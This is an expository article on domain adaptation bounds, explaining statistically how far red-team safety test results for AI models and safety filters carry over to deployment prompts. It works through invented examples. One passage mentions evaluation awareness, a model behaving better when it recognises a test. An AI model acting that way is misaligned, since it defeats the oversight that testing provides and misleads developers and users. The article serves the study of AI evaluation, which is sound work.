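# Domain adaptation bounds: how far guarantees from red-team testing carry over to deployment

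## What a red-team result guarantees, and for which prompts

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that studies systems used on one kind of data after being trained or tested on another. Its central theoretical results are bounds, which limit how high the error rate on the new data can be, given the error rate on the old data and some measure of how much the two differ. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) introduces the problem with a spam filter. A provider trains the filter on mail from its current users and then installs it for a new user. People generally agree on what spam is, but each gets a different mix of mail, so the filter may be less accurate for the new user.

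Safety tests of AI systems raise the same problem. Before releasing a model, developers commonly have a red team, which can be a group of people or another program, write prompts intended to make the model misbehave, and then count how often it does. After release, the model receives prompts from users, most of whom want help with something like homework or a spreadsheet. The count covers only the red team's prompts. Drawing a conclusion about users' prompts requires a further assumption about how the two sets of prompts relate, and much of domain adaptation theory consists of such assumptions and what can be concluded from each.

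### Source, target and failure

The test prompts come from the source distribution, S, and the prompts in deployment come from the target distribution, T. Each distribution assigns probabilities to possible prompts. A failure is a reply that breaks the standard the developer wants to check, such as one with working instructions for a weapon. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a failure on one run and not on the next. The function g(x) gives the probability that the reply to prompt x is a failure. The source error is the average of g(x) over prompts from S, and the target error is its average over prompts from T.

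*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true criterion for failure, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply violates policy, from the judge, a person or program that stands in for it during the test. Red-team studies usually publish an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that the judge counted as successful. The paper treats this fraction as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is well defined only once the testers have specified the criterion, the distribution of harmful requests and the conditions under which the attacker works. A model therefore has no single failure rate, only a rate on S for a given criterion and set of conditions.

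S and T can differ in several ways, and the simplest is covariate shift: the prompts are distributed differently, but the correct label for any given prompt is the same in both. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, illustrate it with a survey on whether a city is overpopulated. A pollster who stands on the main square meets mostly people from the crowded centre and hears "yes" too often. Nobody's opinion depends on where the pollster stands. The sample just holds too many people of one kind. In the same way, if a model's chance of failing on each prompt is the same in testing and in use, the gap between the two errors comes entirely from the mix of prompts:

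target error − source error = Σ g(x) · [T(x) − S(x)],

where the sum runs over all prompts x, and S(x) and T(x) are the probabilities of x under the two distributions.

The covariate shift assumption can fail. A developer may tighten its content policy between the test and the release, or the same question about a lethal dose may be fine from a pharmacist and alarming from someone else. Kouw and Loog call it concept shift when the labels change while the inputs stay the same, and they point out that nobody can correct for it without labelled examples from the target. In red-teaming, those examples are judged replies to real users' prompts, which a pre-release test lacks.

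### What zero failures in n prompts establish

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from S and the model fails on none of them. If the source error is p, a single draw passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability has sunk to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small drug trials in which no patient has the side effect of interest. For n above about 30, the formula gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

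AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark of harmful instructions, has 520 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that after 520 prompts without a failure, the source error is at most 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts, at 95% confidence. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer, 3/520 = 0.58%. Testing 2,100 prompts without a failure lowers the limit to 0.14%, and a tester who wants to exclude a failure rate of one in a thousand needs 2,995 prompts without a failure.

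The 95% describes the procedure. A model whose source error exceeded 0.57% would pass all 520 prompts less than 5% of the time, so a tester who sees a clean run and declares the rate to be below 0.57% will seldom be wrong. This is much weaker than showing that the model does not fail. By Kaur's calculation, a model that fails once in a thousand prompts still has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520. Carter and Woolson similarly caution clinicians against calling a treatment harmless because a small trial found no harm. In their worked example, seven patients without hearing loss are enough to rule out a rate of 31% at 90% confidence, but the true rate could be lower than that and still far from safe.

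Even for S, the arithmetic depends on conditions that real tests often don't meet. Benchmark writers tend to produce prompts in families, as variations on a modest number of templates, and a model that handles one member of a family will probably handle the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation, but clustering clearly makes a clean run easier to get and therefore weaker evidence.

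Adaptive red-teaming is a more drastic case, because Kaur counts a hundred probes from one expert, each shaped by the reply to the last, as a single trial. If that campaign finds nothing, n = 1, and the formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that another such campaign would succeed. This bound is vacuous, meaning that it is so large it excludes almost no error rate.

A failure rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur takes an example from the model card for Claude 2, a model that the AI developer Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic reported that on 4 of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response that the judge rated more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of them were rated more harmful than the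 refusal. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive responses.

The judge can also miss failures. If it misses half of all true failures, whatever the prompt, zero judged failures in 520 still caps the judged rate at 0.57%, but the true source error could be twice that, about 1.15%.

### Failures where the testers rarely look

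Even with independent draws, one reply per prompt and a perfect judge, the result applies only to S. The standard guarantees of statistical learning rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average over a sample strays from the average over the distribution it was drawn from. Kouw and Loog note that the inequality does not apply to the average over a different distribution.

A simple counterexample shows that a low source error does not guarantee a low target error. Suppose the model fails on every prompt in a set A and on no others, where A might be the prompts in a language that the red team hardly ever uses. Suppose also that A has probability 0.0001 under S and 0.40 under T. The source error is then 0.01%, below the limit of 0.57%, and the model has a 95% chance of passing 520 prompts without a failure. The target error is 40%. Covariate shift holds because each prompt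 gets the same verdict under S and T. The tester's claim about S is also correct, so the high target error is not the result of an unlucky test sample.

Kaur states the general form, in which A can be arbitrarily unlikely under the test distribution S and arbitrarily close to certain in deployment. A clean test therefore does not limit the target error unless something links the two distributions. More testing helps only slowly. If A has probability 0.0001 under S, the tester needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, and if A has probability zero under S, no number of draws will hit it.

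The counterexample would be a poor forecast of how a real model behaves. Failures plausibly spill over from one kind of prompt to similar ones, and a model that failed completely in one language would probably show some failures in others. But this is an assumption about how failures on S relate to failures on T, and a count of passes on S cannot establish it. There are also reasons not to take this assumption for granted. Kaur finds that the wording of two public benchmarks differs considerably from that of ordinary chat traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes most pre-release evaluations as unrepresentative and generally recognisable as tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test (evaluation awareness), the set A could be every prompt that lacks the telltale signs.

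### A running example

The example below is invented and uses round numbers. It divides all prompts into three kinds and gives each kind's share of the red-team sample and of real use.

| Kind of prompt | Invented instance | Share in S | Share in T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | A request for an email that tricks people out of their bank passwords | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary request | A request for a week of dinner recipes | 0.25 | 0.97 |
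| Disguised harmful request | A request for the same email, as a prop for a detective novel | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Harmful requests make up 75% of S and 3% of T. The mix of harmful requests also differs, with 93% of them direct in S and a third in T. Correcting for the overall proportion of harmful requests would therefore not be enough to turn one column into the other.

Now take two imaginary models. The first complies with 10% of direct harmful requests and handles everything else properly. Its source error is 0.70 × 0.10 = 7%, and its target error is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1%. The second refuses every harmful request, direct or disguised, but gives a dangerous answer to 2% of ordinary ones, perhaps a wrong dose in reply to a question about medicine. Its source error is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.5%, and its target error is 0.97 × 0.02 = 1.94%. On the red team's prompts the first model fails fourteen times as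 often as the second. Among users the second fails about nineteen times as often as the first. (The count treats all failures as equally bad, which a developer might well dispute.)

The second model could also pass the test. With a source error of 0.5%, it has a 7% chance of no failures on 520 prompts. Its tester would then correctly report a source error below 0.57%, even though the model fails on more than three times that share of users' prompts. Ordinary requests are 97% of what the model will see, but a sample of 520 prompts from S contains only about 130 of them. With zero failures in 130, the tester can conclude only that the failure rate on ordinary requests is below 2.3%.

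### Why red teams skew their samples

Red-team prompts are chosen to make a model fail, so they are not a representative sample of ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes red-teaming as a search for vulnerabilities, in which testers design inputs to bring out worst-case behaviour, and it warns that finding no risks does not mean that the risks are low. Early public datasets have the same skew. For example, the conversations released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) came from explicit attempts to make a model say offensive and harmful things. This is the right way to sample for finding faults, and the faults found are real however often they occur in use. But the percentage of red-team attempts that succeed is misleading when read as a forecast of how often the model will fail in deployment.

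The skew can raise or lower the percentage, though selection often raises it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports an interview with a practitioner who had built a test set by keeping only prompts that had already drawn a harmful response, according to an automatic classifier, so all the original responses to those prompts counted as failures. OpenAI built the tests it reports for GPT-5.4 Thinking around cases its existing models handled badly, and it warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic".

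A test set can also be too easy. In its documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI noted that recent models scored close to perfectly on its standard set of requests for disallowed content, and it introduced a harder set based on production data. A model could have a source error near zero on the old set and still fail on the kinds of conversation the new one covers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for evaluations with challenging prompts and evaluations with representative prompts. These are two different source distributions, and only the second is meant to resemble T.

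### A fixed model and a trained filter

So far the question has been whether a finished model's measured failure rate carries over from S to T. Developers also label red-team prompts as harmful or harmless and use them to train a safety filter, a classifier that decides which prompts to block. The question then is whether the filter's accuracy on S carries over to T.

The filter fits the definitions of Ben-David and colleagues directly. A hypothesis is a function h that assigns 0 or 1 to every input, a labelling function f gives the correct answer, and the error of h is the probability that h(x) and f(x) disagree. The hypothesis class, H, is the set of all filters that training might return, for example every setting of a neural network's weights. The zero-failure bound for a finished model does not involve H, because it applies to a single model that was fixed before the prompts were sampled.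 A filter, however, is chosen from H because it does well on the sampled prompts. Some members of H will do well on them by luck, so a guarantee has to hold for every member of H at once.

For a finite class, Kouw and Loog give the standard allowance: with probability 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the error on the sample by at most

√[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n],

where |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class. With 520 labelled prompts and δ = 0.05, this comes to 6 percentage points for a single filter chosen in advance and 10 points for the best of a thousand. (The formula has to cover any number of mistakes, which is why it is so much looser than the zero-failure bound.) And it too compares S only with S.

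Once training is over, the filter is fixed, and a tester can measure its source error on fresh prompts as with any model. But training on S produces a filter that suits S. In the running example, a filter that blocks every prompt is right on 75% of S and 3% of T. A better filter blocks direct harmful requests and lets everything else through. Its error is 5% on S and 2% on T, so it improves in deployment by that measure. However, it misses one in fifteen of the red team's harmful requests and two in three of the users'.

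## The basic bound: source error, divergence and best joint error

### The total variation bound

The filter that blocks only direct harmful requests has an error of 5% on the red team's prompts and 2% on users' prompts. Before release, its developer can measure only the first, so a bound on the target error must use quantities the developer can measure or is willing to make assumptions about.

The simplest bound follows from the formula for the gap under covariate shift, which sums g(x) · [T(x) − S(x)] over all prompts. Each failure probability g(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when the model always fails on prompts that are likelier under T than under S and never fails on the rest. The gap can therefore be no larger than the total of T(x) − S(x) over the prompts that are likelier under T. Statisticians call this total the total variation distance between S and T. It also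 equals the largest difference between the probabilities that S and T give to any one set of prompts. So

target error ≤ source error + total variation distance.

Ben-David and colleagues prove a version of this for classifiers. It has an additional term for cases where S and T have different correct labels, namely the average difference between the two labelling rules. (They use twice the total variation distance, which is valid but looser than it needs to be.)

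In the running example, ordinary requests make up 25% of S and 97% of T. No other combination of the three kinds of prompt has a share that differs more between S and T, so the total variation distance is 0.72 if prompts within each kind have the same distribution in both. For the filter, the bound is 0.05 + 0.72 = 0.77, while the true target error is 0.02. The bound also applies to chatbots, because it uses only the failure probability g(x). For the imaginary model that complies with a tenth of direct harmful requests, the bound is 0.79 and the true target error is 0.001.

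This is very pessimistic because the distance takes the maximum over all sets of prompts, including sets that no plausible filter would misclassify. With real prompts it would be worse. If the red team and the users never write the same prompt word for word, the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous for every model, even if the two groups ask for much the same things.

Ben-David and colleagues also object that nobody can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Suppose a tester draws two batches of 10,000 prompts from T, and no prompt occurs twice. The set of prompts in the first batch makes up 100% of that batch and 0% of the second. The estimated distance between the batches is therefore 1, the maximum, although both came from the same distribution.

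Avoiding this would require much larger samples. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) considers the easier task of deciding whether two distributions over n items are identical or at least ε apart in L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. It proves that the required sample size grows in proportion to the larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and n^(1/2)/ε². Even a vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10³⁰ sequences of ten words, so for ε = 1 the formula gives on the order of 10²⁰ prompts.

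Other distances are easier to estimate but don't solve the problem. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) gives a test for the Euclidean distance between two distributions over n items, and the sample size it needs does not grow with n. But two distributions with no overlap can have a Euclidean distance of only about 1/√n, which is practically zero for 10³⁰ items.

### Comparing S and T only where filters disagree

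Comparing S and T on fewer sets avoids this problem. Ben-David and colleagues took this idea from *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, a 2004 paper by Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke. One fixes a collection of sets in advance and finds the set whose probability differs most between the two distributions. If the collection is simple enough, that difference can be estimated from a finite sample.

For a domain adaptation bound, the collection has to include the sets on which a filter can make mistakes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), used the sets of inputs that some member of H labels 1, which here are the sets of prompts that some filter flags. In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2007), Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues restated the theorem with what they called a small correction, replacing those sets with the sets on which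 two filters disagree.

In an invented example, one filter flags every prompt that names a weapon, and another flags every prompt that asks for instructions. Each filter flags half of the prompts in S and half in T, so the 2006 divergence is zero. But the two features mostly occur together in S, where the filters disagree on 20% of prompts, and mostly apart in T, where they disagree on 80%. If the instructions filter is always right, the weapon filter's error rises from 20% in S to 80% in T, although the 2006 theorem would imply that it cannot rise.

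The corrected quantity is the HΔH-divergence. Write S(h ≠ h′) for the probability that filters h and h′ disagree on a prompt drawn from S, and T(h ≠ h′) for the same probability under T. Then

HΔH-divergence = 2 · max |S(h ≠ h′) − T(h ≠ h′)|,

where the maximum runs over all pairs of filters in H. (For infinite classes, the definition uses the supremum.) The factor of 2 is a convention that makes the divergence run from 0 to 2, and only half of it enters the bound. That half is never larger than the total variation distance, because it is a maximum over fewer sets.

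### The derivation

The derivation compares the filter of interest, h, with the best joint hypothesis, which is the member of H with the smallest sum of source and target error. Call this filter j. Its two errors add up to the best joint error, λ. If f is the correct labelling, then

λ = S(j ≠ f) + T(j ≠ f).

The only tool needed is a triangle inequality for disagreements. If h is wrong about a prompt, then either h disagrees with j, or h agrees with j and j is wrong too. Under T this gives

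T(h ≠ f) ≤ T(h ≠ j) + T(j ≠ f).

Because h and j both belong to H, the divergence limits how much their disagreement can change between S and T:

T(h ≠ j) ≤ S(h ≠ j) + ½ divergence.

The triangle inequality, now applied under S, turns the disagreement back into errors, because h and j can only disagree on a prompt if at least one of them is wrong about it:

S(h ≠ j) ≤ S(h ≠ f) + S(j ≠ f).

Substituting each line into the one before leaves the source error of h, half the divergence and the two errors of j:

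target error ≤ source error + ½ divergence + λ.

The bound holds for every h in H. It does not assume covariate shift, because each use of the triangle inequality involves the labels of only one distribution. If the correct labels differ between S and T, λ accounts for the difference. Suppose the developer decides after the test to permit requests presented as fiction, so disguised requests in T are no longer violations. A filter that flags direct and disguised requests is still perfect on S but is now wrong on 2% of T. A filter that flags only direct requests is wrong on 5% of S and perfect on T. If no filter in H has a lower combined error on S and T than the first one, λ is 0.02.

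### Why λ appears

Under covariate shift, the total variation bound has no λ because total variation compares S and T on every set of prompts, including the set a filter gets wrong. The HΔH-divergence compares them only on sets where two members of H disagree. A filter h is wrong where it disagrees with f, and this is a disagreement between two members of H only if f belongs to H. If it does, and the labels are the same in S and T, j can be f and λ is zero. Otherwise, the derivation has to compare h with f through j, which adds λ to the bound.

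A class may lack the correct labelling because its classifiers don't have the information they need. A filter that reads only the text of a message cannot distinguish a pharmacist's question about a lethal dose from the same question asked by someone else, so it will misclassify some of these messages, and λ will be above zero however good the training is.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets a large λ as the lack of a shared rule, meaning that no classifier in the class works well on both distributions and that making the inputs more alike will not fix this. The source labels can still be informative when λ is large. In an extreme case from Blitzer and colleagues, every target label is the opposite of the source label. Anyone who knew this could work out the target labels exactly, but a classifier trained on the source data would do terribly on the target.

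Blitzer and colleagues expected λ to be small in the applications they had in mind. Ben-David and colleagues explain why for one of them, sorting Amazon reviews into positive and negative. Book reviews and kitchen goods reviews use different vocabulary, but a single classifier that gives positive weight to all words of praise and negative weight to all words of complaint would probably work for both. They concede that measuring λ requires labelled target data, and that a developer with enough of it would not need to adapt a source classifier. Later impossibility theorems show that λ cannot simply be dropped from the bound.

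The same derivation applies to a finished chatbot that always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Each member of H is then a failure pattern, a set of prompts on which the model might fail. The correct labelling marks no prompts, because a failure is never the right outcome. If H includes the pattern "never fails", λ is zero, and the failure rate can rise from S to T by at most half the divergence.

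H then encodes an assumption about how failures on S relate to failures on T, which a bare count of passes lacks. If the tester's H includes the earlier pattern of failing on every prompt in one rarely tested language, half the divergence is at least 0.40 − 0.0001 = 0.3999, and the bound allows a target error of about 40% even after a perfect test. To tighten the bound, the tester has to argue that the model could not fail in this way.

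### The running example with two hypothesis classes

Suppose training returned the filter that flags only direct harmful requests, but could have returned any of four filters: flag nothing, flag direct requests, flag direct and disguised requests, or flag everything. These four filters form six pairs. The labels are the same in S and T.

| Pair of filters | Where they disagree | Share in S | Share in T | Difference |
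|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing / direct | Direct | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Nothing / direct and disguised | Direct, disguised | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Nothing / everything | All prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Direct / direct and disguised | Disguised | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Direct / everything | Ordinary, disguised | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Direct and disguised / everything | Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

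Half the divergence is the largest difference, 0.72. The filter that flags direct and disguised requests is always right, so λ is 0. The bound on the target error is

0.05 + 0.72 + 0 = 0.77,

which is no better than the total variation bound. Although H contains only four filters, two of them disagree on exactly the ordinary requests, which is the set where S and T differ most.

Suppose instead that H contains only two filters, one that flags direct requests and one that flags direct and disguised requests. They disagree only on disguised requests, which make up 5% of S and 2% of T. Half the divergence is 0.03, λ is still 0, and the bound is

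0.05 + 0.03 + 0 = 0.08.

The prompts, the filter and its true errors are all unchanged. Removing two filters that nobody was going to deploy has lowered the bound from 0.77 to 0.08. (Even 0.08 is too high by 0.06. Disguised requests are rarer in T than in S, so the filter's error falls by 0.03, but the divergence uses the absolute difference and the bound adds 0.03.)

The bound of 0.77 is high because it uses a single divergence that has to work for every member of H. A filter that flags everything is wrong only about ordinary requests, so its error is 0.25 on S and 0.97 on T. Its bound is 0.25 + 0.72 = 0.97, which equals its target error, so the divergence can't be less than 0.72, even though the error of the direct-request filter changes by only 0.03.

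The same shift thus raises the bound more for a richer class. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with source and target points mixed together on a plane. A linear classifier fails to separate the two groups, but one with curved boundaries separates them fairly well, so the estimated divergence is much larger for the curved class. A large neural network could probably pick up many small differences in wording between red-teamers and users. If some pair of networks in H disagrees on nearly all of one group's prompts and hardly any of the other's, half the divergence is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous.

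A smaller H can reduce the divergence, but it can also have a larger λ. In the extreme case, H contains only the filter that flags direct requests. The divergence is then zero, because H has no two hypotheses that disagree. The filter is also the best joint hypothesis, so λ is the sum of its source and target errors, 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. Adding the source error of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.12. This bound is useless to the developer because calculating it requires the target error of 0.02, which it was supposed to limit.

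The bound of 0.08 has a milder form of the same problem. The inequality holds for any class that contains the filter, so the developer can choose the two-member class. But setting λ to zero assumes that one of the two members is right about every user prompt, and therefore that the deployed filter can be wrong only about disguised requests. Most of the improvement from 0.77 to 0.08 comes from that assumption, which the red-team test did not check on T.

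### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

Unlike λ, the divergence does not depend on labels. A developer can estimate it from a set of red-team prompts and a set of user prompts without anyone judging which are harmful. The method is to train a classifier to tell which set a prompt came from. If the best such classifier is wrong about a fraction e of a pool with equal numbers from S and T, then

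½ divergence = 1 − 2e.

The divergence is zero when the domain classifier can only guess (e = 0.5) and reaches its maximum when the classifier is never wrong (e = 0). Ben-David and colleagues stated this in 2006 for their original divergence. For the HΔH-divergence, the domain classifier must use two members of H, assigning the prompts on which they disagree to one distribution and the rest to the other. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) writes out both possible assignments, since either may have the smaller error.

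With the four-filter class, the best domain classifier assigns ordinary requests to the users and harmful ones to the red team. It misclassifies 25% of S and 3% of T, so e is 14% and half the divergence is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, as before. With the two-filter class, the best domain classifier assigns disguised requests to the red team and everything else to the users. It misclassifies 95% of S and 2% of T, so e is 48.5%, barely better than guessing, and half the divergence is 0.03.

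The formula requires the best domain classifier in the class, which can be infeasible to find. For linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, even approximating the smallest error is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. In practice, researchers train a classifier by standard methods and use its error as e. If the class contains a better one, e is too high and the estimated divergence is too low. Ben-David and colleagues therefore warn that their estimate is a lower bound on the divergence, whereas a valid limit on the target error needs an upper bound.

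This error is dangerous for a safety claim, because a badly trained domain classifier makes the red team's prompts look more like users' prompts than they are. A classifier that separates the two sets with few errors on fresh prompts is more informative, because it shows that the divergence for its class is large.

### How many prompts the estimate needs

Even the best domain classifier for a sample can be misleading, because a rich class will contain classifiers that pick up accidental differences between two samples. The theorem allows for this with a term that depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of H, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which H can produce every possible combination of labels. Redko and colleagues give the standard example of straight lines that divide a plane. Lines can produce all eight labellings of three points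 that do not lie on one line, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen, so the VC dimension is 3. Linear classifiers with k features have dimension k + 1. For other classes, the dimension can be unrelated to the number of adjustable parameters. For example, one family of sine curves has a single parameter and infinite dimension.

The four-filter class has VC dimension 1. It can label a disguised request either way, but it can't produce every combination of labels for an ordinary request and a direct one, because every filter that flags ordinary requests also flags direct ones.

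Let v be the VC dimension of H, and let the developer draw m unlabelled prompts from S and m from T. The 2009 theorem of Ben-David and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

target error ≤ source error + ½ estimated divergence + 4 · √[(2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ.

The theorem uses the exact maximum over the two samples as its estimated divergence, so it does not cover an estimate from an imperfectly trained domain classifier. It also uses the true source error, so estimating that error from a finite test adds uncertainty.

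The square-root term is large even for simple classes. With v = 1, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.19. If the estimated divergence equals the true one, the bound for the two-filter class rises from 0.08 to 0.27, and the bound for the four-filter class rises from 0.77 to 0.96. (For a handful of sets like these, a direct calculation would need a much smaller allowance, but the theorem has to cover infinite classes too.)

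For realistic classes the term is far larger. In their experiments on Amazon reviews, Ben-David and colleagues used linear classifiers with 1,600 features, the most frequent words and word pairs, so v = 1,601. They had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. With m = 5,000, the term is about 9.7, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. They left the term out, reasoning that the unlabelled samples were large. It would take about 730,000 reviews from each side to bring the term below 1, and about 420 million to bring it down to 0.05.

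The factor of 2 in front of v is also uncertain for some classes. It comes from their claim that the VC dimension of the disagreements is at most twice that of H, which they justify by representing a disagreement as a small network of threshold units. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) cites a result for arbitrary classes with a factor of 10, which would roughly double the square-root term.

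### What the theory predicted in experiments

Blitzer and colleagues tested whether the bound moves in the same direction as the error, but did not use it to certify error rates in their experiments. They wrote that comparing the bound directly with measured error was impractical, because λ is unknown, the divergence is computationally intractable and the VC dimension is too large to be a useful measure of complexity.

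In their 2006 experiment, Ben-David and colleagues studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The source was text from the *Wall Street Journal* and the target was biomedical abstracts. The researchers described each word and its context in three ways, trained a tagger on each description, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart.

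| Description of the text | Estimated divergence (0 to 2) | Training loss on source | Tagging error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 million features | 1.796 | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of features | 0.223 | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations chosen by structural correspondence learning | 0.211 | 0.07 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning starts from features that are frequent in both kinds of text and describes other features by how often they occur with them. It reduced the estimated divergence without losing much of the information the tagger needs, and it had the lowest target error. The random combinations reduced the divergence almost as much, but they destroyed information about the parts of speech, and the tagger did badly.

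With all 3 million features, the domain classifier misclassified only 5% of the text, so half the divergence was at least 0.90. A bound that includes this term rules out almost no target error rates, yet the tagger labelled about three-quarters of the words in the biomedical text correctly. (The comparison is loose because the theorem concerns two labels and the tagger uses many.) When the divergence is large, the bound does not rule out a high target error, but the actual error may still be moderate.

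The experiments on Amazon reviews showed a similar pattern. The target was clothing reviews, and the sources were reviews of other products. On a scale from 0 to 1, Blitzer and colleagues estimated the distance from clothing as 0.78 for books, 0.715 for DVDs, 0.447 for electronics and 0.336 for kitchen appliances. More distant sources generally led to higher errors on clothing. This is evidence that an estimated divergence can help rank possible sources, for instance when a developer has to choose the test set that most resembles users' prompts, but the estimate is not an upper bound on the failure rate.

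### Adding labelled prompts from the target

The theory also covers developers who have a few labelled target prompts, perhaps from a limited early release. Ben-David and colleagues consider training that minimises a weighted error,

α · target error + (1 − α) · source error,

with both errors measured on the labelled examples. With α = 0 the training uses only red-team prompts, and with α = 1 it uses only users' prompts. For any filter in H, the true weighted error differs from the true target error by at most

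(1 − α) · (½ divergence + λ).

Raising α therefore reduces the effect of the shift, but it also increases the random error because the result depends more on the small target sample. The best α balances the two effects.

Once there are more than about v/A² labelled target examples, the bound is lowest when training uses only those examples, even if the supply of source examples is infinite. Here A is the sum of half the estimated divergence, its sampling allowance and λ. For the Amazon reviews, Ben-David and colleagues set v to 1,601 and A to 0.715, which gives a threshold of roughly 3,130 target reviews. With A = 0.1, the threshold would be about 160,000. These thresholds come from minimising an upper bound, so they need not be optimal for the true error, although in the review experiments the α that minimised the bound also gave low measured errors.

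A developer with several test sets can apply the same method to a mixture of them. The divergence from T may be large for a set of harmful requests and for a set of ordinary requests, but much smaller for a mixture of the two in the right proportions. λ must also be small for the mixture, so the class must contain one filter that has low error on both the mixture and T.

Labelled target prompts are even more useful for testing than for training. If the developer keeps some out of training and the finished filter labels all of those prompts correctly, the zero-failure formula bounds the target error without using the divergence or λ, because the test prompts come from T.

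## Why the best joint error cannot be left out

### What λ means for a safety filter

A developer who has no labelled prompts from T must use the general bound, with its unknown λ. Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was small and dropped it in their experiments on Amazon reviews, but this developer cannot check that assumption without labels from T.

For a safety filter, λ is small when a single filter in H correctly classifies almost all red-team prompts and almost all users' prompts. In the running example, "flag direct and disguised requests" is such a filter. Now suppose the filters can only search for forbidden phrases, which disguised requests avoid. H no longer contains that filter, and three filters remain.

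| Filter | Source error | Target error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Flag direct requests | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Flag everything | 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.22 |

The smallest sum is 0.07, so λ has risen from 0 to 0.07. Half the divergence falls from 0.72 to 0.69, because both pairs with a difference of 0.72 included the missing filter. The bound for the filter that flags direct requests is now 0.05 + 0.69 + 0.07 = 0.81, up from 0.77, although the filter makes the same errors as before.

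Red-team labels can show that λ is large. Each filter's joint error includes its source error, so λ is at least the lowest source error in H, which is 0.05 here. But the labels can't show that λ is small, because joint error also includes error on T, which they don't measure. A developer who left λ out here would get a limit of 0.74, far above the true target error of 0.02. In other cases, leaving it out gives a limit near zero for a filter that is always wrong on T.

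### Covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough

If the divergence and λ are both small, a filter with a low source error also has a low target error. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition. In their setting, a learning algorithm receives any number of labelled examples from S and unlabelled examples from T, and must return a classifier.

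Their first construction has a tiny divergence. Inputs lie on a line, and H contains the filters that flag everything to the left of a single cut-off. S is uniform over 1,000 evenly spaced points, and T is uniform over 1,000 other points that alternate with them. Two filters disagree on the points between their cut-offs. The number of points from S and the number from T in any such stretch differ by at most one, so half the divergence is 0.001.

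All the points in S are harmless. The points in T are either all harmless or all harmful, and the algorithm has to work in both cases. Covariate shift holds in both, because S and T share no points, so no point can have two different labels. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, harmless examples from S and unlabelled points from T.

Whatever filter the algorithm returns, the share of T that the filter gets wrong in one case is the share it gets right in the other. The two target errors therefore add up to 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. So for every algorithm and every sample size, the target error in one of the two cases is at least 0.5 with probability at least one half.

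If T is harmless, λ is 0 because the filter that flags nothing makes no errors. If T is harmful, the best compromise is to flag only the leftmost point, which belongs to T, and λ is 0.999. (The paper expresses these quantities through the spacing between the points, with looser constants.) Assuming a small λ rules out the harmful case, which neither the data nor the covariate shift assumption can do.

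The same construction limits what a tester can conclude about a finished filter. Suppose the filter flags nothing. Its source error is zero and half the divergence is 0.001, so without λ the bound on its target error would be 0.1%. But the true target error is 0% in one case and 100% in the other, so no bound below 100% is correct in both.

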